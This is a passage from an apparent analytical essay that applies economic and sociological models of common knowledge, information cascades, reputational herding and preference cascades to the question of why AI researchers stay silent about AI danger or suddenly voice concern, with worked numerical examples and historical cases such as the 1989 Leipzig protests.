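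The public signal can affect what people do even when they ignore it in estimating θ. This happens in a limiting case where both kinds of signal become extremely accurate, but private ones improve much faster. If the public signal is 1/3, Morris and Shin's formula implies that people invest only when θ is above about 0.57, instead of 0.5, because each person still suspects that the low public signal has made the others slightly more cautious. This is about as close as these models come to the permission account, although here the public signal discourages investment instead of permitting it.

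As empirical evidence, Morris and Shin mention that financial briefings given on conference calls with hundreds of participants move markets more than the same information given one to one, but they offer no data. They also cite an indirect test by Michael Chwe. Advertisers pay more per viewer for the Super Bowl than for smaller broadcasts, and Chwe found that those who pay this premium sell products that people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers and beer, rather than products like batteries. That fits the theory, although Chwe had to judge in advance which products belonged in which group.

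### How much extra weight?

A second model gives a formula for the extra weight. In Morris and Shin (2002), *Social Value of Public Information*, people choose a position on a scale instead of a yes or no. Each wants her position to be close to the truth, θ, and also close to everybody else's. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching the others. Her best position is

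(1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average position).

She has a public signal with precision α and a private one with precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. To estimate θ as accurately as possible, she would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium she gives it

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

With equally precise signals and r = 0.8, the public signal's weight is 1/1.2, or 0.83, where accuracy alone would give 0.5. It gets the extra weight because it also helps her predict the others, who have all seen it, while her private signal is much less useful for that. With equal precision, the public signal has half the weight in her estimate of θ, three quarters in her estimate of the average person's estimate, and seven eighths in her estimate of what the average person thinks the average person thinks. The more she cares about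 matching people, the more these higher-level estimates affect her choice.

Suppose researchers are deciding how worried to sound about some danger, on a scale from 0 to 10. A well-known report supports a 2, and one researcher's own equally reliable evidence supports an 8. Her honest estimate is 5, but with r = 0.8 she will say 3. If the report had supported an 8 and her own evidence a 2, her honest estimate would still be 5, but she would say 7. So she can sound calm or worried while holding the same belief, depending on which evidence is public.

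This supports part of Yudkowsky's claim. Even when everyone is rational, two signals that are equally good evidence can move people by very different amounts only because one is public. Laboratory experiments can test this prediction directly.

An alarm's content still matters in this model, because the weight on the public signal depends on α. If the signal carries no information, α is 0 and so is the weight, however much people want to match each other. When the signal does carry information, the desire to match amplifies its effect, so a strong response to a public warning reflects both the information and that desire.

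A signal with no content can matter only if there are several equilibria. Economists call such signals sunspots, although William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the nineteenth century, thought they really did affect the agricultural economy. Suppose it is common knowledge that half the staff must speak for the effort to succeed. They could all follow the rule "speak if the canteen bell rings at noon", and the rule would be self-fulfilling, because anyone who heard the bell would expect the others to speak. Ignoring the bell would be just as self-fulfilling, because nobody would expect the others to respond to it. The theory shows that a meaningless alarm can work, but doesn't explain how people come to share one reading of it.

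### Do public signals spread mistakes?

People who give a public signal more weight than its accuracy deserves also copy its errors. Morris and Shin's 2002 paper became well known for showing that better public information can therefore leave people worse off. They measured social welfare by how close people's positions are to the truth. They left out the matching motive because, in their model, one person's gain from matching is another's loss.

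Their formulas give the following figures when r = 0.8 and the private signal has a precision of 1. The error is the average squared distance between people's positions and the truth.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight people give it | Average squared error | Error if they weighed it by accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
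| 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

A poor public signal leaves people further from the truth here than no signal would, and even a good one helps less than it should.

Commentators took the paper as a warning to central banks not to reveal too much. Svensson (2006) argued that the model actually favours openness. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This requires r to be above 1/2, which means people care more about matching each other than about being right. Because (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never larger than 1/8, the variance of the public signal's error must also be more than eight times that of a single person's private signal. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any individual does. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private one is always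 better than none.

In their 2006 reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions. They noted that a public signal becomes better than none at a precision of β(2r − 1), which is close to the precision of private information when r is near 1. More interestingly, they pointed out that the original model assumes everyone's errors are independent, which is wrong if a whole group has absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom. In their example, a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which partly repeats the public's mistake, or a noisier one that doesn't. In one version, the best estimate leaves an average squared error of about 0.39, against 0.35 for the noisier one. Svensson preferred a different value for how strongly the shared mistake affects the bank's information, and under his value the best estimate is clearly the better choice, with an error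 of 0.20. James and Lawler reopened the dispute in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (2007), finding that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger once the central bank can also act on what it knows.

Svensson's argument from resources is weaker for warnings about a new danger than for central banks. No institution has decades of data on a new danger, and the experts have mostly read the same papers, so the public signal may not be good enough to meet the threshold.

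A deeper reason not to apply the central-bank result here is that the harm from a public signal depends on whether coordination benefits society, as Angeletos and Pavan showed in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007). In Morris and Shin's model it has no social benefit, so any weight people give a signal in order to match each other is wasted. In a model where each firm's investment makes the others' more productive, firms coordinate too little, and more precise public information always raises welfare, even if it makes total investment more volatile.

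Speaking out has elements of both. When a researcher softens her stated view to avoid standing out, matching others benefits nobody else and hides what she knows. When a warning can succeed only if many people give it together, they need to coordinate. A public signal that gets them to do so is useful if the warning is right, but if the warning is wrong, the signal leads to a large mistake that private doubts might have prevented.

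### When one person's action makes another's unnecessary

In the cases so far, people gained more from acting when others also acted, which makes their actions strategic complements. In many emergencies actions are strategic substitutes, because one call to the fire brigade is enough. The staff example avoided this by giving the benefit b only to those who spoke. If silent colleagues also received it, hardly anyone in a large company would take on the burden of speaking, since one more voice would almost never decide the outcome.

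Morris and Shin also solved their 2002 model for substitutes. If people want to differ from the average with strength ρ, the share of weight on the public signal becomes α/(α + β(1 + ρ)). When the two signals are equally precise and ρ = 0.8, that share is 0.36, less than the 0.5 that accuracy alone would give. Angeletos and Pavan found the same reversal in a broader class of models. When people already use their information efficiently and their actions are substitutes, they are better off, for a given level of accuracy, knowing different things. For example, volunteers looking for a lost child would all search the same wood if they had all heard the same report.

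Publicity can even stop people from acting. Suppose ten people each notice a fault. Anyone who reports it loses 0.3, and each of the ten gains 1 if anybody reports it. Someone who thinks she alone has noticed will certainly report it. Now suppose an announcement makes it common knowledge that all ten have noticed. If they all reason alike, each must expect to do equally well by reporting or by leaving it to the others, which requires a 30% chance that none of the other nine reports. Each then reports with a probability of about 12.5%, and there is a 26% chance that nobody does. Morris and Shin cite a related result from 1997 by the economist Siew Hong Teoh, who found in a model of voluntary contributions to public goods that keeping people uncertain can make the group better off.

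If an announcement also made one of the ten responsible for reporting the fault, that would remove the difficulty, because she would expect nobody else to report it and the others would expect her to.

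## Theory: how informed people come to stay silent

The people in the models above decide at the same time, but researchers usually speak one after another. Each hears what earlier colleagues concluded without seeing all their evidence. This can produce an information cascade, a run of choices in which people rationally ignore their own information and copy those before them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) developed the idea independently.

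### How a cascade starts

Suppose researchers say, one after another, whether a new AI system is dangerous or harmless, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, hears the earlier verdicts, and tosses a coin if undecided.

1. Ann has only her own evidence and says whatever it suggests.
2. Ben can infer Ann's evidence from her verdict. If his own agrees with it, he says the same. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
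3. Suppose both say "harmless". If the system really is harmless, the chance of this was 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. If it is dangerous, the chance was 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. So before Cara considers her own evidence, the odds are 5 to 2 that the system is harmless. If her evidence points to danger, it halves the odds to 5 to 4. She still puts the chance that the system is harmless at 5/9, or 56%, and says "harmless".
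4. Dan knows that Cara would have said "harmless" whatever her evidence was. He learns nothing from her verdict, so he reasons exactly as she did, and so does everyone after him.

If Ann and Ben disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with Cara. The first two verdicts start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9, so the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is 2/7, or about 29%. That is only slightly better than the 33% error rate of one researcher working alone. If 101 researchers pooled their evidence and went with the majority of it, they would be wrong about 0.03% of the time.

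A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. Suppose Ann speaks first and her evidence is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than anyone else's. Ben should then copy her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him. As a result, the whole group is wrong whenever Ann is, which is 30% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that doctors fell into something like a cascade over tonsillectomy. For decades they removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and only local medical opinion seemed to explain the difference. Cascades that started differently by chance would produce this variation, but doctors could also have been protecting their reputations.

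### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the evidence of the few people who spoke before it began, no matter how many join later. Suppose a thousand researchers have said "harmless", and then a public report that is right only 60% of the time suggests danger. The report is less reliable than any single researcher's evidence, but it lowers the odds of harmlessness from 5:2 to 5:3. A researcher whose own evidence also points to danger now puts the chance of danger at 55% and says so, which means that people are using their own evidence again.

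So a weak public warning can change what a whole field says by adding a little evidence. An outside observer could easily mistake this for the effect that the permission account describes.

Because cascades are fragile, they are also a doubtful explanation for calm that lasts many years. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a sequence of 1,000 people would reach the right cascade if each person's evidence were right 75% of the time. The probability was 81% with no public news, 86% with one public release on average, and 98% with ten. AI researchers have had far more news than that, but much of it concerns what AI can do. That news breaks a cascade about danger only if people agree on what it implies about danger.

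### Being wrong alone

Cara sincerely thinks there is probably no danger. Other people may keep their own view but hide it. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers copy each other's investments and ignore substantial private information because they care about their reputations in the labour market. This is reputational herding, in which people agree with their peers because being wrong alone harms their reputations more than being wrong together.

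Suppose two advisers report in turn to an employer, and the situation is again equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Each adviser has a 50% chance of being able, and neither knows whether she is. Able advisers all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the others see only noise. Once the truth comes out, an employer who expects honest reports will judge the second adviser as follows.

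| What the second adviser did | Chance that she is able, if she proves right | Chance that she is able, if she proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first adviser | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first adviser | 53% | 13% |

Now suppose the first adviser says "harmless" and the second sees evidence of danger. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so she thinks danger and harmlessness are equally likely. On average, the employer will put her chance of being able at about 56% if she agrees and 33% if she dissents. Dissent looks like incompetence because two able advisers would never disagree. So she says "harmless". An employer who realises that she would have said this whatever her evidence learns nothing about her and keeps the estimate at 50%, which is still better for her than 33%.

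Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required able people to make some of the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding generally doesn't require this. Suppose able advisers' evidence is independent, but everybody starts 60% confident that the system is harmless. After the first adviser says "harmless", a second adviser with evidence of danger is back at 60% confidence that it is harmless. Saying "harmless" gives her the better chance of being right, and an expected reputation of 48% instead of 42%.

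This version fits warnings about danger especially well. An employer might want to hear about a 40% chance of disaster. But the adviser's reputation depends only on whether she proves right, so she predicts the more likely outcome, no disaster, and the employer never hears about the risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen call such herding inefficient when the employer would have decided differently with direct access to the adviser's information.

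### Doubting the calm and doubting the alarm

A scientist who doubts their colleagues' view of AI has a reason to sound as if they share it, whether those colleagues are calm or alarmed and whichever view came first. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

Outside the model, the two scientists have different chances of getting credit for being right. A scientist who correctly warns of human extinction gains nothing from being right. If the disaster doesn't come during her career, she may look wrong even if the danger was real. The scientist who doubts the alarm looks a little better with every quiet year, and if she is wrong about extinction, nobody will be left to blame her. So reputation probably discourages warnings of extinction more than it discourages reassurance, at least among people who expect others to judge them by results. The difference is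 smaller for lesser harms, such as a serious cyberattack, because people would survive to credit the scientist who warned them.

An employer who is already certain of an adviser's ability won't change his mind because of one unusual opinion, so famous scientists can safely dissent in either direction. What they say is a poor guide to what junior colleagues would say if dissent were equally safe for them.

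### Telling the causes of silence apart

Cascades and reputational herding can happen even when everyone judges their colleagues correctly. Dan knows that Cara's verdict is uninformative, and a shrewd employer knows why his advisers agree. Pluralistic ignorance begins when people assume that such agreement reflects what their colleagues privately think. A newcomer who hears ten colleagues sound calm and doesn't realise that some are protecting their reputations will think she is almost alone in worrying.

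It's also possible that silent experts are unconcerned. Devenow and Welch (1996) point out that investors who all buy the same popular stocks may just have received similar information. Similarly, AI researchers who have read the same papers could reach the same calm conclusion without copying or fearing anybody. Some eminent experts are unconcerned. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the danger seriously. According to TIME's profile *Yann LeCun*, he has called existential fears about AI "preposterous" and likened them to an "apocalyptic cult". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he still describes AI as just another set of tools. An expert can therefore know the field well and be calm, but we can't infer from LeCun's example how many silent researchers agree with him.

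| Why experts are silent | What they would say anonymously | What they think of their colleagues | What should end the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: they have set their own evidence aside | That danger is less likely than not, though their own evidence may suggest otherwise | Roughly right | New public evidence, even if it is weak |
| Reputational herding: they keep their evidence but hide it | That they are worried | Possibly right | A smaller penalty for dissent |
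| Pluralistic ignorance: they misread others | That they are worried | Wrong: they think too few are worried | Information about what others think |
| Lack of concern | That they are not worried | Possibly right | Evidence strong enough to change their minds |

An anonymous survey of researchers' own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views can separate most of these explanations. It cannot easily distinguish a cascade from a real lack of concern, because in both cases people say they think the danger is unlikely. To tell these two apart, the surveyor would also have to ask what each person's own evidence suggested before she considered anyone else's opinion. If a cascade had wrongly led people to think the danger was unlikely, about two thirds of those who joined it would report evidence of danger.

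Anonymity could lower the penalty for dissent, as could asking people for their views before they hear each other's. Bikhchandani and colleagues recommend something similar for medicine, where a patient seeking a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said. Gathering opinions independently also prevents cascades from starting, since nobody has a verdict to copy.

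Information about what colleagues think can reduce reputational herding too, but only if it reaches whoever is judging the speaker. Telling the adviser privately that others share her worry doesn't change how her employer will judge her. If the employer also learns that others share it, and she knows he has, a warning no longer makes her stand out from her colleagues.

### Is concern about AI a cascade?

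Some people think the copying has gone toward alarm. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, addressed effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. He suspected that few of those who gave estimates of when advanced AI would arrive had worked them out for themselves. He thought people were treating each other's estimates as independent when they might all come from the same ten or so people, which would make everyone overconfident. He asked people to say whom they were relying on whenever they gave an estimate.

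Clarke describes the mistake of treating copied opinions as independent evidence, which Cara doesn't make. Suppose a researcher hears ten colleagues say that advanced AI is near, while her own evidence suggests that it isn't. If she counts each opinion as independent evidence that is right two times in three, the ten opinions give odds of 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1 that AI is near. Her own evidence lowers the odds only to 512 to 1, so she is 99.8% sure. If the ten were in a cascade like Cara's, she should be 56% sure. A weak public report would hardly affect her confidence, so this kind of agreement can last much longer than a rational cascade. To correct her mistake, she needs to find out who copied whom.

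One commenter offered some anecdotal support, recalling that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. They had heard it from clever people they trusted. He asked a few of those clever people, and they had heard it from others or from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning, but the prediction came true about a year later. When people copy a view, their agreement is weaker evidence for it, but the view can still be right.

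Clarke also surveyed people about whom they relied on. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. That suggests more independent thinking than he had feared, although people may like to say they think for themselves, and the respondents were volunteers.

Another commenter doubted that exchanging arguments would solve the problem. People who hear technical reasons for an estimate may think they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. Experts may also have chosen their subject because they already believed in it. He noted that in one survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference", in which worried people dismiss sceptics so automatically that a sceptic's doubts make them expect advanced AI even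 sooner.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* makes the broader argument that fear appeals and exaggerated threats increasingly crowd out careful debate, though it accepts that many critics of AI are level-headed. It also argues that news coverage adds to the panic by focusing mostly on existential risk. The process it describes is closer to an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a danger seem more likely, than to the model with Ann and Ben. None of these arguments settles whether AI is dangerous. Clarke's essay is mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, and people who dismiss the danger may also have copied their opinion.

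Saying that a disaster is unlikely can also hide a sizeable chance of one. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* criticizes early coverage of the coronavirus, in which commentators said that it probably wouldn't be a disaster but gave no probability. If they thought the chance of a devastating pandemic was even 10%, that should have been the headline.

Cara's "harmless" likewise leaves out a 44% chance of danger. If the researchers thought a warning worthwhile at a 10% chance of danger, the cascade would be towards warning instead. Even with reassuring evidence, Ann would put the danger at 33% and issue a warning. Everyone after her would also warn, whatever their evidence, and their agreement would be as uninformative as unanimous calm. If the researchers gave probabilities instead of verdicts, those who came later could work out the evidence behind each one. Bikhchandani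 and colleagues cite a 1991 result by In Ho Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the right one. Giving probabilities works against cascades in both directions, but people who fear for their reputations could still adjust their numbers towards the consensus.

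## Theory: why expressed concern can change suddenly

A weak public report can break an information cascade because it adds a little evidence. The opinions people express can also change suddenly even when nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Sociologists and economists worked out how this happens by modelling riots and revolutions.

### One person in a hundred

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

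If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

The thresholds in this example are contrived, but thresholds that follow a bell curve can give a similar result. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has already joined, F(r) will have joined by the next round, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, it stops at about four people. With the same average and a standard deviation of 13, almost everyone joins, because the slightly wider spread means a few more people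 are willing to join early.

Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that 1% of a city's people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% will contain one person who starts and nobody who follows. So two AI companies that hire from the same pool could have equally worried staff and still differ widely in how many speak out.

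Thresholds reflect what people stand to lose as well as their private concern, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer before joining a strike. He also cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't particularly want to break the law but joined in because they would have lost status by holding back. Mass action can therefore be as misleading about what people privately want as mass silence.

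The model requires much less than common knowledge. Each person only has to see or guess how many others have acted, and doesn't need to know what those people know about each other.

### How hidden concern comes out

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, derived them from preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to publicly state views they don't privately hold. In his model, people choose a public position based on how it affects their reputation and their sense of integrity. The benefit to their reputation grows with the number of people publicly on the same side, and the harm to their sense of integrity grows with the distance between their public and private positions. They ignore their own influence on the outcome because it is so small.

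A simple version with made-up numbers shows how these combine. Let x be a researcher's private concern about AI, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of her colleagues she expects to voice concern. If she voices concern herself, she gets S from reputation and x from integrity. If she sounds calm, she gets 1 − S and 1 − x. Voicing concern is better when S + x exceeds 1, so her threshold for S is 1 − x. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers in four groups.

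| Number of researchers | Private concern | Share they must expect to speak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | More than 15% |
| 25 | 0.75 | More than 25% |
| 20 | 0.55 | More than 45% |
| 25 | 0.20 | More than 80% |

Everyone expects the others to sound calm. Nobody voices concern, so the expectation proves correct, although average private concern is 0.60.

A newspaper then reports that 20 of the researchers are about to sign an open letter. The report contains nothing new about AI, and nobody's private concern changes. But everybody now expects 20% to speak, which is enough for the first group. Once those 30 have spoken, the second group joins them, making 55, and then the third, making 75. The last group would need to see more than 80% speak, so it keeps sounding calm. This is a preference cascade, in which each person who speaks makes it safer for the next.

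A false report would have worked just as well if people had believed it. The report would have failed if it had mentioned only ten signatories. It would also have failed if only half of the first group had read it, because 15 speakers are not quite enough to bring in anyone else.

Suppose instead that the researchers had received new evidence about AI that raised everyone's concern by 0.1. The four thresholds fall to 5%, 15%, 35% and 70%. Everyone still expects calm, so nobody speaks, and the evidence seems to have had no effect. But a report that ten people will sign is now enough to start a cascade, and this time the cascade brings in all 100. An observer would probably attribute it entirely to the report.

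Kuran drew the same distinction for revolutions. Growing private discontent can make a revolution possible but can't start it. A jump in the opposition's expected support can start one, but only if discontent has already made it possible. He measured "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. In the laboratory, the new evidence raises this potential from 0.60 to 0.95 without any outward sign. If real groups work like this, an alarm that moves people by giving them permission may still depend on evidence that reached them years earlier.

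The example keeps private concern fixed by assumption. In practice, researchers who learn that 20 colleagues are worried may become more worried themselves.

### Impossible beforehand, inevitable afterwards

Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even the people working for them. In Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before the revolution came. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive. Kuran argued that they were all judging by public behaviour, and so were the citizens hiding their discontent from each other.

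After a revolution, people stop hiding their grievances, so historians can easily find enough of them to make the outcome look inevitable. Kuran adds that people tend to look for causes as big as the event, and that those who joined late have good reason to say they were always opposed. The same could happen in the laboratory, where 25 researchers whose private concern is only 0.30 have an incentive, after the second cascade, to say they had been worried for years.

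Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Governments that most people privately despised therefore looked invincible, and opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear of showing what they thought. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he argued that revolutions would continue to surprise people for the same reason.

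Surprise is weak support for the theory, though, because outsiders can be surprised even when participants have judged each other correctly. Protest may have become less dangerous. Before the Iranian revolution, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, and Kuran himself attributes much of the revolution to reduced repression. People who already knew that their neighbours hated the Shah might have waited until protesting was safer.

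### What people learned from the crowds in Leipzig

In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays. According to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. There had been no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the government violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people.

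Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. She argued that turnout revealed some of what people privately knew about how malign the regime was, and that the regime could not survive once this became public. In her account, a crowd matters most when it is bigger than people expected. Turnout by moderates also reveals more than turnout by extremists, who would probably have marched anyway.

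In Kuran's account, a hesitant citizen learns from a big crowd that she would have plenty of company, while in Lohmann's she learns that the regime is worse than she thought. The permission and evidence accounts of alarms disagree in much the same way.

The sudden growth of the protests fits both readings. Their slow decline fits Lohmann's better, since people had less to learn from each new march, whereas in the simplest threshold model large crowds should have kept drawing people in. But demonstrators may also have gone home because they had got what they wanted.

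The decades without mass protest seem to fit Kuran's reading better. After 1953, East Germans hardly needed a crowd to teach them that their government was repressive, although they may not have known how bad other people's experiences had been. Berliner Zeitung (2025) reports that tens of thousands were already marching when the party press first mentioned a demonstration, on 17 October. People must have learned about turnout in other ways, but this doesn't show what they concluded from it.

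Survey evidence casts some doubt on Kuran's assumption that people ignore their own influence. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, used a representative survey of Leipzig residents to study who had protested. Among the personal incentives they examined, political discontent combined with a sense of personal influence stood out. But the survey took place in autumn 1990, after the protests had succeeded, and Lohmann called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". Opp replied that we still learn more about the protesters' attitudes from the surveys than from her formal model. He thought the surveys showed that protesters had overestimated their chance of success.

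In that formal model, a group can have more than one stable level of protest even if nobody cares about reputation. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, which happens if at least three of them revolt. Each person's cost of taking part is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only she knows it. In one equilibrium, nobody takes part. In another, each person has about a 28% chance of taking part, and the revolt succeeds about 57% of the time. So a jump from silence to protest doesn't by itself show that people had been hiding their views to protect their reputations.

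Both processes probably occurred in Leipzig, and the same crowds would have driven both. Telling them apart would have required asking the same people what they thought of the regime before and after they saw the turnout.

### When repetition makes a danger seem likelier

In the laboratory example, people changed their public statements but not their beliefs. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how an availability cascade changes beliefs too, because repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. Some people repeat the claim because they have come to believe it, and others repeat it to look good. Sceptics may keep quiet to look good too, which makes the claim seem more widely accepted than it is.

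Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built next to buried chemical waste, and the scare over Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. Every step in a cascade can happen whether the claim is true or false, so people could also come to believe that a danger is imaginary because they keep hearing that it is. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns to set off such cascades sometimes do good, but as safeguards they propose giving civil servants more insulation from public pressure and setting up a scientific database that anyone could easily consult.

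The size of a shift in expressed concern is therefore weak evidence about the danger. In the laboratory, average private concern was 0.60 when nobody spoke and still 0.60 when 75 people did. Someone who read only public statements would have thought a calm group had become overwhelmingly worried.

A large shift in expressed concern is evidence of danger only to the extent that such shifts are more common when the danger is real. Suppose the chance of a shift is 30% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was real should raise that estimate to about 27% after seeing a shift. She would learn more by finding out what people privately believed before the shift, and why. The same applies to the warnings that AI company staff gave in 2026.

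### What would count against the theory?

A theory that explains both silence and its end may seem to fit any evidence. Someone who accepts it can read calm among researchers as hidden concern, and sudden worry as the start of a cascade. Kuran's theory is especially open to this objection because a revolution can follow from a change in private views, in expectations or in the rewards for taking each side. Afterwards, somebody can usually find a change in at least one of them. The theory also implies that people will fail to predict revolutions, so each surprise appears to confirm it.

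Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, uses the Iranian revolution to raise a deeper difficulty with explaining sudden change. People acted largely on their best guesses about what others would do, and those guesses could change quickly in ways that neither they nor observers could predict. Explaining an event by its causes implies that anyone who had recognised those causes at the time would have expected it. If participants were as confused as Kurzman thinks, there may be no set of causes that would have led anyone to expect the revolution.

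Still, researchers can test parts of the theory even if they can't predict when a shift will come. If an anonymous survey before a shift found that people privately held the calm views they expressed, preference falsification couldn't explain their calm. Such surveys are possible even under a dictatorship. Lohmann notes that an East German youth research institute ran anonymous written polls, usually with more than 1,000 respondents. If repeated surveys found that private concern rose at the same time as public concern, new evidence would be a better explanation than permission, although an availability cascade could produce the same pattern.

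The theory would also be weaker if people's willingness to act didn't depend on how many others they expected to act. Granovetter discusses Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They look coordinated, but they are mostly reacting to the rain. Granovetter accepted that his model is in effect falsified where nearly everyone's threshold is 0% or 100%. Researchers can check whether expectations matter by changing them. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues gave supporters of two German movements high or low official estimates of turnout before a protest. Laboratory tipping experiments allow closer control.

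A harder test is to estimate thresholds in some groups and use them to predict what others will do. Granovetter describes David Dozier's attempt, which used data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her characteristics, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. His predictions were far better than standard methods, and many were almost exactly right, when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but they were worse when the characteristics explained less than half. Nobody could have measured some of the characteristics in advance, so even the good results were not true forecasts.

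## Laboratory experiments on common knowledge, cascades and tipping

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell everyone the same facts about a situation and change only what each person knows about the others. This makes laboratory experiments a good test of the permission account, which predicts that the same facts will influence people more when made public.

### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, asked online players to imagine being a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs with the other. In one version, working alone paid 1. On a good day, making hot dogs paid each of them 1.1 if both tried, but someone who tried while the other worked alone got nothing. All the players learned that it was a good day, but they differed in what they learned about their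 partner, as the table shows for the baker.

| What the baker learns besides the price | Share who tried to make hot dogs | Average earnings from trying |
|---|---|---|
| Private: the messenger can't say what the butcher knows | About 15% | At most 0.17 |
| Second level: the butcher knows the price, but not that the baker knows it | About 50% | 0.17 |
| Third level: the butcher also knows that the baker knows, but not that the baker knows this | About 50% | 0.55 |
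| Common: a loudspeaker announced the price to both | About 85% | 0.94 |

The shares are the rounded figures Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a lecture report from the Association for Psychological Science, gives them as about 10%, just under half and about 90%. The last column assumes that the butcher behaves like players with the same information. At the second level, for example, he has only private knowledge, and about 15% of players with private knowledge tried, so trying earns the baker 0.15 × 1.1, or about 0.17.

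The price was the same in every row, so doubt about the price can't explain why the loudspeaker worked so much better than the messenger. This result is a clean example of the permission account's first prediction. The paper concludes that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that "licenses them to coordinate".

Players didn't behave like the careful reasoners in Rubinstein's e-mail game, though. At the second level, half of them gave up a certain payoff of 1 for a gamble worth about 0.17. Even after the loudspeaker announcement, trying to coordinate wasn't quite justified, because at these payoffs a player needs to be 91% sure that her partner will try too. Thomas also reported that changing the payoffs or the number of players made little difference in the private condition. People seem to have treated the announcement as a cue to go ahead, without weighing the odds very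 closely.

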